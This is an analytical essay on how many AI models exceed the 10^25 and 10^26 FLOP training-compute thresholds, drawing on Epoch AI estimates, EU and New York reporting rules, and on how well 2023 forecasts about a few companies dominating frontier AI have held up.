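Seven of the 33 estimates come from benchmark scores alone. They are for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GLM-4-Plus. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question, and took the median across benchmarks. It fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since including older, less efficient models would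 have made the estimates too high.

The average error of 2.2 comes from removing models with known compute from the data, one at a time or as a family, and estimating their compute as if it were secret. The error's 90% range is 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | Known FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
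| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

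Five of the seven estimates were too high. Two models below 10^25 FLOP, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were estimated to be above it, and no model above it was estimated to be below. Seven tests are too few to prove a bias, but if there is one, it wrongly adds models to the list.

If the estimates were too high by a factor of 2.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus would each fall to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 Turbo would be at about 10^25. The other four models would stay above 10^25. If the estimates were too high by a factor of five, the far end of the range, only GPT-4.5 would stay above it. Even then, the number of developers would barely change, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have other models on the list. Only Zhipu AI would depend on a single model, GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10^25.

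### The six models nearest the threshold

Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to calculate any of these estimates, but they vary a great deal in reliability. A benchmark-based estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 with an error of a factor of 2.2 could mean anything from 5 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25, so it would give almost no indication of whether the model passed 10^25.

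- Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 itself. Rounding matters here, because the EU threshold catches only models above 10^25.
- Inflection-2.5 is there by assumption. Inflection claimed to have used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would be 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and had presumably used at least as much.
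- Pangu Ultra and GLM-4 rest on disclosed parameters and data, so they are probably right to within a few tens of per cent. For Pangu Ultra, at 7% over, that is still not enough to be sure.
- Aramco's Metabrain has the same kind of estimate, but Epoch AI labels it low-precision.
- Mistral Large depends on a cloud price. If Mistral paid 10% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the model would fall to the threshold.

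Removing all six leaves 27 models from 9 developers, because Inflection, Huawei and Aramco have nothing else on the list. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, including the video models Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance. Adding all 22 would give 55. A forecast for mid-2025 that was six below the listed count would therefore not be clearly wrong, but one that was 20 above it would be right only if almost all of those 22 models belonged on the list.

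### The first models above 10^26 FLOP

In October 2024, Epoch AI believed that no model in its data had passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first to do so. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 is based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch AI treats the best-documented figures in its database as accurate to within a factor of three. If that applies to Grok-3, the lowest plausible value is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

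The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much less certain. Epoch AI listed it at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and marked the figure as speculative. The reasoning starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumes that Anthropic scaled up for a larger model. That gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with 10^26 in the middle. GPT-4.5 is listed below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, but that figure is based on benchmarks, and the usual error, a factor of 2.2, would be enough to raise it to 1.4 × 10^26. On the mid-2025 evidence, one model was above 10^26 FLOP and two others had a fair chance of being above it.

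Grok 4 came next, in July 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 and Grok 4 make up the minimum of two models above 10^26 FLOP, both from xAI. The minimum might be one, because Epoch AI's 2025 rule counts a base model once however many finished models its developer makes from it. Under that rule DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, and so would Grok-3 and Grok 4 if xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3's base further.

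### Why the 2026 count is so uncertain

The largest known training run as of 2026 produced a model from July 2025, but it would be surprising if that were really the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok-3, that rate would put the largest run of September 2026 at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times the known record. The leading developers seem to have both fallen behind this trend and stopped revealing enough for anyone to tell how large their runs are.

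There is decent evidence of a slowdown in 2025. Transformer, citing Epoch AI's work, reported that OpenAI used less compute for pretraining, the long first stage of training, on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

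But the slowdown concerns 10^27 FLOP and is weak evidence about 10^26, which needs a tenth as many chips. The main obstacle to counting models above 10^26 is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training compute. Even in 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores used to fill part of this gap, but it no longer works for the models that matter. Reasoning models use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without any extra training, so Epoch AI declined to use the method on o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also declined to use it on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the models used to fit the curves. Because of efficiency gains since then, the method would have overestimated its training compute. Nearly every major laboratory had reasoning models by the end of 2025,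 so the method had broken down within about a year of o1's release.

Reasoning models also make it harder to decide what counts as a training run. Developers produce them largely through reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces whatever led to the good ones. This step was once cheap, but by autumn 2025, Transformer reported, training after pretraining had grown so much that its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining itself.

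Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model is below 10^26 FLOP if only pretraining counts. A New York law, summarized in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts the model above 10^26. If the developer then repeats the reinforcement learning on the same base model for a different product, two models could well be above the threshold under New York's test, but still at most one under Epoch AI's 2025 rule. GPT-5 may be a real example. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's pretraining used less than 10^26 FLOP, but its total depends on a quantity that OpenAI has not disclosed.

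### How many developers could have done it

Hardware roughly limits how many developers could pass 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100 chips and 95 days. By You's estimate, the H100, the Nvidia chip that followed, is about three times as good. At the same efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 40,000 H100s for three months. You's minimum of 200,000 processors for 10^27 FLOP implies about 20,000 for 10^26 FLOP.

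Five developers have far more compute than a 10^26 FLOP training run requires. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI would have needed about 8% of the processors it had at the start of 2025 for such a run. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could in principle finish one in about two and a half days.

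Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance were on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers with hardware for large-scale training. Amazon belongs with them because it trains its own Nova models and is one of five companies that together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That brings the total to nine. The case for including Microsoft and Amazon is strong, while the case for ByteDance is weaker. Alibaba and Tencent might raise the total further, but Epoch AI's estimates of chip use don't yet cover Chinese laboratories.

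Nine developers could have trained such a model, but some of them surely had other uses for their chips, so five is the more believable figure for late 2026. All five had had the means for at least a year and were competing for the top of the capability rankings, and there is already the speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The figure of five is still an inference from the developers' resources, because only xAI has a reasonably firm estimate above the threshold.

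One large data centre could complete dozens of such runs in a year, so there is no useful ceiling of this kind on the number of models. This makes Epoch AI's median projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027 hard to check against public information.

### Official registers

Governments could settle much of this because they can demand figures that outsiders have to guess. According to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 52*, providers may argue against the systemic-risk classification when they notify the Commission that a model has met the threshold. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of November 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither this list nor the total number of notifications it has received. Once published, the list could be shorter than a count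 based only on compute, because some providers may successfully contest the classification.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, about safety and security, went to developers that the Commission did not name, although Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. This figure is not comparable to Epoch AI's count of 33 models, because it counts companies and the duty to publish a summary starts far below 10^25 FLOP.

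The United States has no federal register of these models because the reporting rule under the 2023 executive order was never finished. Some states have since adopted the same threshold. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York and California both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Publishing one to comply with the law implies that a company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. But companies can also publish frameworks voluntarily, so counting them would not give a reliable total.

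New York may produce the first official count. It opened a registration portal in November 2026, and large frontier developers operating in the state must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but gives no total. The article defines a large developer by revenue alone, so the listing is only weak evidence that either company has passed 10^26 FLOP. The state's new oversight office will issue annual reports, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A count from the register would cover developers rather than models, and would omit any with less than $500 million in revenue or no operations in New York. It could also include some that had started a qualifying training run without finishing it.

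## The forecast that only a few companies could keep up

In 2023 many people in and around the AI industry expected the number of serious developers to shrink. Each generation of models cost several times as much to train as the one before, and chips and experienced researchers were scarce. The developer with the best model could also expect to earn the most and spend that money on the next model. Most people who made this argument were talking about frontier models, and very few gave a number or a date.

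### What the holders of this view predicted

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, made the boldest claim while raising money in spring 2023. In a pitch that TechCrunch obtained, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). AIwire reported that Anthropic wanted $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, while VentureBeat gave a target of as much as $5 billion over two years. VentureBeat also linked the news to fears of "industrial capture", in which a handful of people and companies control many of the resources for AI.

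Anthropic's claim has a rough date and a clear standard, the frontier, but "anyone" is ambiguous. It could mean only new entrants or also include established rivals such as OpenAI. Investors would probably have understood it in the wider sense, which also made the pitch stronger. In the pitch, Anthropic estimated that its own planned model would take around 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had taken about twice that, by Epoch AI's later estimate.

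Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known remark at an Economic Times event in India, which Mollman (2023) dates to 7 June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president for the region, asked how an Indian team might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like GPT-4. In DailyAI's account, Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and told Indian founders not to try, but added that it was their job to try anyway.

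Altman was answering a question about a very small company, though Zee News quotes the question without the budget Anandan had in mind. According to Analytics Drift, Anandan asked about three very good engineers with $10 million each, as opposed to $100 million. Bhagat (2023), in *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*, describes a start-up with about $10 million in all.

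Few forecasters gave a number, but Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, forecast that about five companies would survive.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, set out the fullest argument. Training a model is a large fixed cost, and answering one more query costs very little. If training costs F, each query costs c to answer and users send Q queries, the average cost of a query is

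F / Q + c

They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Spread over a billion queries, $100 million adds ten cents to the cost of each, but over a hundred billion it adds only a tenth of a cent. A newcomer therefore has to pay for training before it has any users, and it needs a very large number of them to match the leader's prices.

Vipra and Korinek also pointed to data that only large technology companies hold, growing secrecy about methods, and a shortage of people who can build leading models. They cited a projection that computing for a single model would cost more than the GDP of the United States by 2036 if models kept growing on trend. They thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly and might end up with one or a few producers.

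But they expected "quite intense" competition behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialized engineers would be enough. They wrote that computing costs at the level models had then reached were "not high enough to deter entry for long". GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, so this comes close to a forecast that other developers would match it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more cautious. Its report *AI Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, described a "concerning market outcome" in which only a handful of firms could create and maintain the leading models. This would happen if firms lost access to data, computing power or other inputs. In a footnote, the CMA calls the outcomes "stylised" and says it is not predicting them. LexBlog's summary places the danger of entrenched market power "in the longer term".

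To show how costs rise with size, the CMA compared Meta's LLaMA, at an estimated $4 million of computing, with the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG, at $100 million. But LLaMA was newer and probably better on most tests, so the comparison also showed how quickly a latecomer could undercut an earlier developer. The CMA acknowledged elsewhere in the report that late movers might free-ride on early ones or learn from their mistakes.

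By April 2024 the CMA was more worried, though its main concern was different. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update to the CMA's first report, describes a few established technology firms gaining influence at every stage, from chips and data to the products people use. Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships* names Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which together had over 90 partnerships and investments. In its press release, the CMA compared the situation with the "winner takes all dynamics" that had produced a few powerful digital platforms.

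The update also cited reports that OpenAI had offered Google researchers up to $10 million a year, as much as the whole budget in Bhagat's version of the question to Altman.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2023 | Nobody catches the leaders of 2025/26 | Model cycles after 2026 | Frontier |
| Altman, June 2023 | A small start-up cannot compete with OpenAI | None | OpenAI's level, not defined |
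| Vipra and Korinek, September 2023 | One or a few producers of leading models, many behind them | None | Frontier |
| CMA, September 2023 | A handful of firms make the leading models, if inputs become hard to get | "Longer term" | Frontier |
| CMA, April 2024 | A few established firms could shape the whole market | None | Market power |

### The score against GPT-4

The concentration view, which held that only "a handful" of developers could keep up, was wrong about GPT-4. The number of developers with a GPT-4-class model rose from one at the end of 2023 to at least 12, and probably 19 or more, by June 2026.

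But hardly anyone made that forecast explicitly. Vipra and Korinek expected the opposite. The CMA's warnings were conditional and were about leading models. Of the statements in the table, only Altman's could easily apply to GPT-4, because in June 2023 competing with OpenAI on foundation models meant competing with GPT-4.

Altman had a good case, given the budget in the question. An Nvidia H100 rented for about $3 an hour in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so $10 million would have paid for about 3.3 million chip-hours. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 57 million chip-hours on A100s. H100s are about three times as fast, so repeating the run on them would have taken about 19 million. Bhagat's start-up could have bought about a sixth of those hours and Analytics Drift's three engineers about half, with nothing left for salaries, data or failed experiments.

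The companies that matched GPT-4 had far more money than that. None of the twelve on the index is Indian, nor is any of the 18 organizations Willison counted on Chatbot Arena. But many people took Altman's remark to mean that only a few American companies could build such a model, and Chinese developers had disproved that by the end of 2024.

The accuracy of Mostaque's forecast of "about five" survivors depends on what counts as surviving. If it means still training one's own GPT-4-class models, five is much too low. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all first appeared on the index between July 2025 and February 2026, and all the large American developers were still active. Five is a much better estimate of how many developers had the resources to compete for the lead.

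### The score against the frontier

The number of developers near the top of the index has hardly changed. The next table counts the developers close to the best score at each date, using scores Epoch AI published in 2026. Where some developers' best scores are missing, the table gives a range or a minimum.

| Distance behind the top score | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
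| Top score | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 142.7 (o1) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Developers within 5 points | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Developers within about 11 points | 3 or more | 4 or more | 8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers within five points on both occasions. Anthropic barely qualified in 2023, when Claude Instant was 4.9 points behind GPT-4, but its position was much stronger by 2026. At the end of 2024, Google was the only other candidate.

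The wider group did grow, and in June 2026 it consisted of the eight developers, five American and three Chinese, that had reached GPT-5's August 2025 score. None was therefore more than about ten months behind. The top score had risen by a little over a point a month since GPT-5, so five points corresponded to four or five months of progress.

The figure for 2025 is less certain. Nine developers had scores above 133.4 by the end of that year, but that threshold is almost 17 points below GPT-5, so nine is an upper limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 were within ten points of GPT-5 when they first appeared on the index, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were almost certainly at least as close. That gives six to nine developers near the frontier in 2025, depending on how close a developer must be to count and which developers have scores.

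Either two or eight developers kept up, depending on what "keeping up" means. A customer who needs the best available model for difficult programming work has few suppliers to choose from. For most other uses, a model as good as last year's best is good enough, and the customer can choose among eight developers. Vipra and Korinek expected this split, with a few firms setting prices for the leading models and the rest competing for the remaining demand. Nearly three years after their paper, no developer had a monopoly on the leading models, so they were wrong on that point, or at least early.

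The models that took the lead after GPT-4 have also held it only briefly, for a median of about seven weeks. This is evidence against a strong first-mover advantage for any single model, but weaker evidence about companies, because a developer can replace its own leading model or regain the lead from a rival with its next release.

### How far behind the open-weight developers were

As far as the evidence goes, the best open-weight models have not fallen further behind, which suggests that the leaders are not pulling away. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. It took the score of the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and found when the best closed models had scored the same. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, a field in which leading developers had put a great deal of effort into their own models.

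On Epoch AI's general index, the first open-weight match for GPT-4 took 16 months. Kimi K2 scored 140.4 in July 2025, about seven months after o1 had passed that level. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 147.2 in February 2026, six months after GPT-5 had passed it. In either case, a stronger open-weight model may already have been available, and an earlier closed model may have reached the same score before o1 or GPT-5 did. Still, these dates give little evidence of a growing lag. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

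A short, steady lag is compatible with both views, which is partly why the argument has lasted. Other developers soon match each new capability, but by then the leaders have moved past it. Some followers may be catching up by copying, since they can study their rivals' published methods or train on their models' outputs, but neither approach will put them in the lead.

Chinese firms are half a year behind in capability but further behind in revenue, and the capability lag seems to be part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The gap in quality can't account for the whole difference, because Chinese firms also have less access to American and European corporate customers and publish many of the best open-weight models, which customers can run without paying the developer.

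### Compute and the money to pay for it

The forecast that only a few companies could keep up was mostly about resources, and its claims about resources have held up best. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, meaning that each chip is counted as a number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak 8-bit operations per second.

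| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Repeating GPT-4's training run in the same amount of time would take about 8,000 H100s, or half a per cent of what OpenAI had by then. Matching GPT-4 is therefore little evidence that a developer could keep up.

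The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales in each year to convert this capacity into a number of chips. As a check, it also estimated the number from OpenAI's spending on cloud services and got 1.64 million chips, very close to the first estimate.

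Anthropic's figure depends on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so it is not a neutral source. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap between the two companies, although Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI laboratory from the rest of the company.

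The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's operating AI compute at roughly 16 million at the end of 2025 if chips took three months to install after sale, or 12 million if they took six. The five developers' share was therefore about 38%, or about half if installation took six months. In May 2026, before it had published these estimates, Epoch AI judged that the share was probably under half. The rest of the compute served cloud customers, smaller language-model developers, recommendation systems and models for other fields. Epoch AI knew little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own efforts, and the five exclude Chinese developers, so they can't be treated as a complete list of developers able to compete.

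The five are nearly the same companies that led in 2023. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models and described Meta as investing heavily to catch up. Two years later, those four and xAI had more compute than any other American developer Epoch AI covered.

Growth at the top has been faster than in the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through what would happen if that difference lasted. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. After t years their share is

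0.2 × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. It is an illustration and Epoch AI presents it as one. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and once two companies use most of the supply, they can't grow much faster than the supply does.

Revenue is paying for the expansion, as the forecasters expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built for its own models, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The data centre has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

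The CMA's warnings fit what happened fairly well. In 2023 it wrote that if models kept growing, perhaps only the largest firms, or those with partnerships for computing power, could develop competitive ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to two of the six firms the CMA named in 2024. But of the six, only Google and Meta were among the eight developers at GPT-5's level in June 2026. The other four mattered mainly as suppliers or investors.

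### The defence that they meant the frontier

The best defence of the concentration forecasts is that they were about staying at the frontier, not matching GPT-4. Altman made this argument when he returned to India in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete with far fewer resources than its American rivals. According to Storyboard18, he told the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that people had perhaps taken his remark out of context. He said he had been speaking at a particular moment in the growth of models, and still thought it expensive "to stay on frontier of pre-trained models".

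The defence is only partly convincing for Altman. Anandan had asked where a small team could build "something truly substantial", which is a much lower bar than the frontier. Altman answered about competing with OpenAI instead, and did not mention that a team might do well some way behind it. The defence is more convincing for Vipra and Korinek, who in 2023 distinguished the frontier from the models behind it and made a separate forecast for each. The CMA also wrote about leading models, and considered that smaller, cheaper ones might be good enough for many uses.

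xAI is the hardest case for the defence. It was founded in 2023 and had not yet been announced publicly when the press reported Anthropic's pitch, but with Grok-3 it had the largest known training run less than two years later. It had money on a scale that few founders can raise, which supports the claim about cost but not the claim that the leaders were out of reach. By June 2026 it was in the group of eight but more than five points behind the leader, and it was renting out a data centre to one of the two companies ahead of it.

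Moonshot, another company founded in 2023, was also among the eight. It ranked below the leaders, but it had far fewer resources than the five American developers. A forecast that only companies with enormous budgets could stay within a year of the frontier would therefore have been wrong, although only such companies have led so far.

Anthropic is itself a counterexample to the idea that a leader cannot be caught. It was behind GPT-4 throughout 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it had 54% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 (about 209,000 H100-equivalents) and 68% as much a year later. By 2026 it was one of the top two developers. This is consistent with its pitch, in which Anthropic predicted that catching up would stop with the models of 2025 and 2026, but it gave no reason why catching up would stop then.

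That forecast can't be scored yet, because the cycles after 2026 have barely begun. If it is right, OpenAI and Anthropic should still be the only two developers within five points of the top after another generation or two, and their lead of six or seven months over the best open-weight models should start to grow. If a new developer takes first place in 2027 or 2028, the forecast was wrong.

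## The forecast that GPT-4-class models would become common

Other people expected the number of developers matching GPT-4 to grow quickly. They argued that no company can keep its methods secret for long, because researchers change jobs, rivals publish their own results, and anyone can build on an open-weight model instead of starting from scratch. A company that charges for its model would then have to compete with free ones of similar quality. If they were right, GPT-4 and any later leading model would hold the lead only briefly.

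The forecasters were right that GPT-4-class models would become common, since at least nine developers had matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024. They were less accurate about how many models there would be and how developers would build them, and they expected far more companies to share the money than did.

### The Google memo of 2023

On 4 May 2023 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document headed "We Have No Moat". A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that they had verified the document but disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the document had appeared inside Google in early April. The leaked version mentions a model from 15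 April, so either Sernau added to it later or Fortune's date is slightly early.

Sernau's argument started from LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 without making the weights public, but they leaked about a week later. Within six weeks, outsiders had built several chatbots from LLaMA. Vicuna, from a group of universities, cost $300 to train, and Berkeley's Koala cost $100. In a test against ChatGPT, users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Another project, Open Assistant, won 48.3% of its comparisons with ChatGPT.

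These projects were cheap largely because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two much thinner matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted model then uses

W + BA

This reduces the number of values to learn from d × k to r × (d + k). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, that is about 66,000 values instead of 16.8 million. Sernau also pointed out that people can stack these updates, so one person can add better dialogue and another can add reasoning. He expected many cheap improvements to outweigh the advantage of a larger model, and called retraining from scratch "the hard path".

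He concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win, that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable, and that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its approach. He gave no dates or number of developers. He compared open models with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, and mentioned GPT-4 only because it was used to grade Vicuna's answers. The memo is therefore not a forecast of how many developers would match GPT-4.

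Sernau could have been right without the number of developers increasing. Someone who applies LoRA to LLaMA has adapted Meta's model and is not a developer in the sense used here, however good the resulting chatbot is. Sernau did mention one company, Cerebras, that had trained open models from scratch, but they were versions of GPT-3.

Open-weight models did reach GPT-4's level. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the first to do so on Epoch AI's index, took more compute to train than GPT-4. Sernau was more accurate about size, because by December 2024 two models small enough to run on a good laptop, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, had passed GPT-4's score. However, Meta and Microsoft had trained these models, not the people with "an evening, and a beefy laptop" whom Sernau had described.

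Sernau's evidence from spring 2023 was also weaker than it looked. The raters compared conversational answers, so they may have rewarded style more than knowledge, as Chatbot Arena's voters probably did with Princeton's model. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven predictions for the year, the first of which was "7-10 GPT-4 level models". He also expected price wars, "very little moat for anyone" and "modest profits, split 7-10 ways". His other three predictions were no massive advance, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and only modest lasting adoption by companies. In an essay that month for GPT-4's first anniversary, he explained that OpenAI had reached that level first, but many others appeared to be catching up.

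Two days before Marcus's post, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) listed four models that rivalled GPT-4: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. All four had come out in the previous four weeks, each from a different company, and none had open weights. With OpenAI, that made five companies. If Marcus meant companies, he was predicting two to five more in almost ten months, a slower rate than in those four weeks.

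Marcus reviewed the list at the start of 2025 and judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. He wrote only that there were now many models, which supports the lower end of his range but doesn't show whether the upper end was right.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, scored the same list at Marcus's request and was much harsher. For each prediction, he wrote down the opposite and asked which fitted better. The opposite of "7–10" was fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP and named 20 from 2024. He thought many of the 22 models Epoch AI could not rule out were probably also GPT-4-class, because developers had become more efficient. He counted over 20 models from more than 10 companies in total, so he marked the prediction as more false than true, though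 "pointing at something real".

The blogger lhl had already scored part of the list in December 2024 and called the first prediction broadly right.

| Prediction | Marcus | Habryka (0 to 1) | lhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Right | 0.35 | Right |
| No massive advance (GPT-5 absent or disappointing) | Right, except perhaps for o3 | 0 | Wrong |
| Price wars | Right | 1 | Half right |
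| Very little moat | Right | 0.8 | Half right |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 | Not scored |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 | Not scored |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right | 0.1 | Not scored |

Habryka's marks add up to 3.25 out of seven. Marcus called the review uncharitable. He conceded that 7–10 was an underestimate, but said that only about two such models had existed when he made the forecast and that people had been surprised to hear they would become widespread. He also wanted credit for his GPT-5 forecast, since nearly everyone had thought the model was imminent. He had a point, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out by the end of the year, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025.

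Someone else in the discussion wrote that people in his circle had commonly expected dozens of GPT-4-level models by mid-2023, based on estimates of training compute and of how many chips Nvidia could make. To them, 7–10 looked low, and "7 or more" would have been a safer prediction. He cited no dated forecast, so his account is weak evidence that anyone did better than Marcus, but it makes the surprise Marcus recalled seem less widespread.

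### Recounting the models of 2024

Habryka's list needs four corrections. Inflection-2 came out in November 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December, but the public could not use it until February 2024. Gemini 2.0 Pro did not appear under that name until February 2025. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because it is small.

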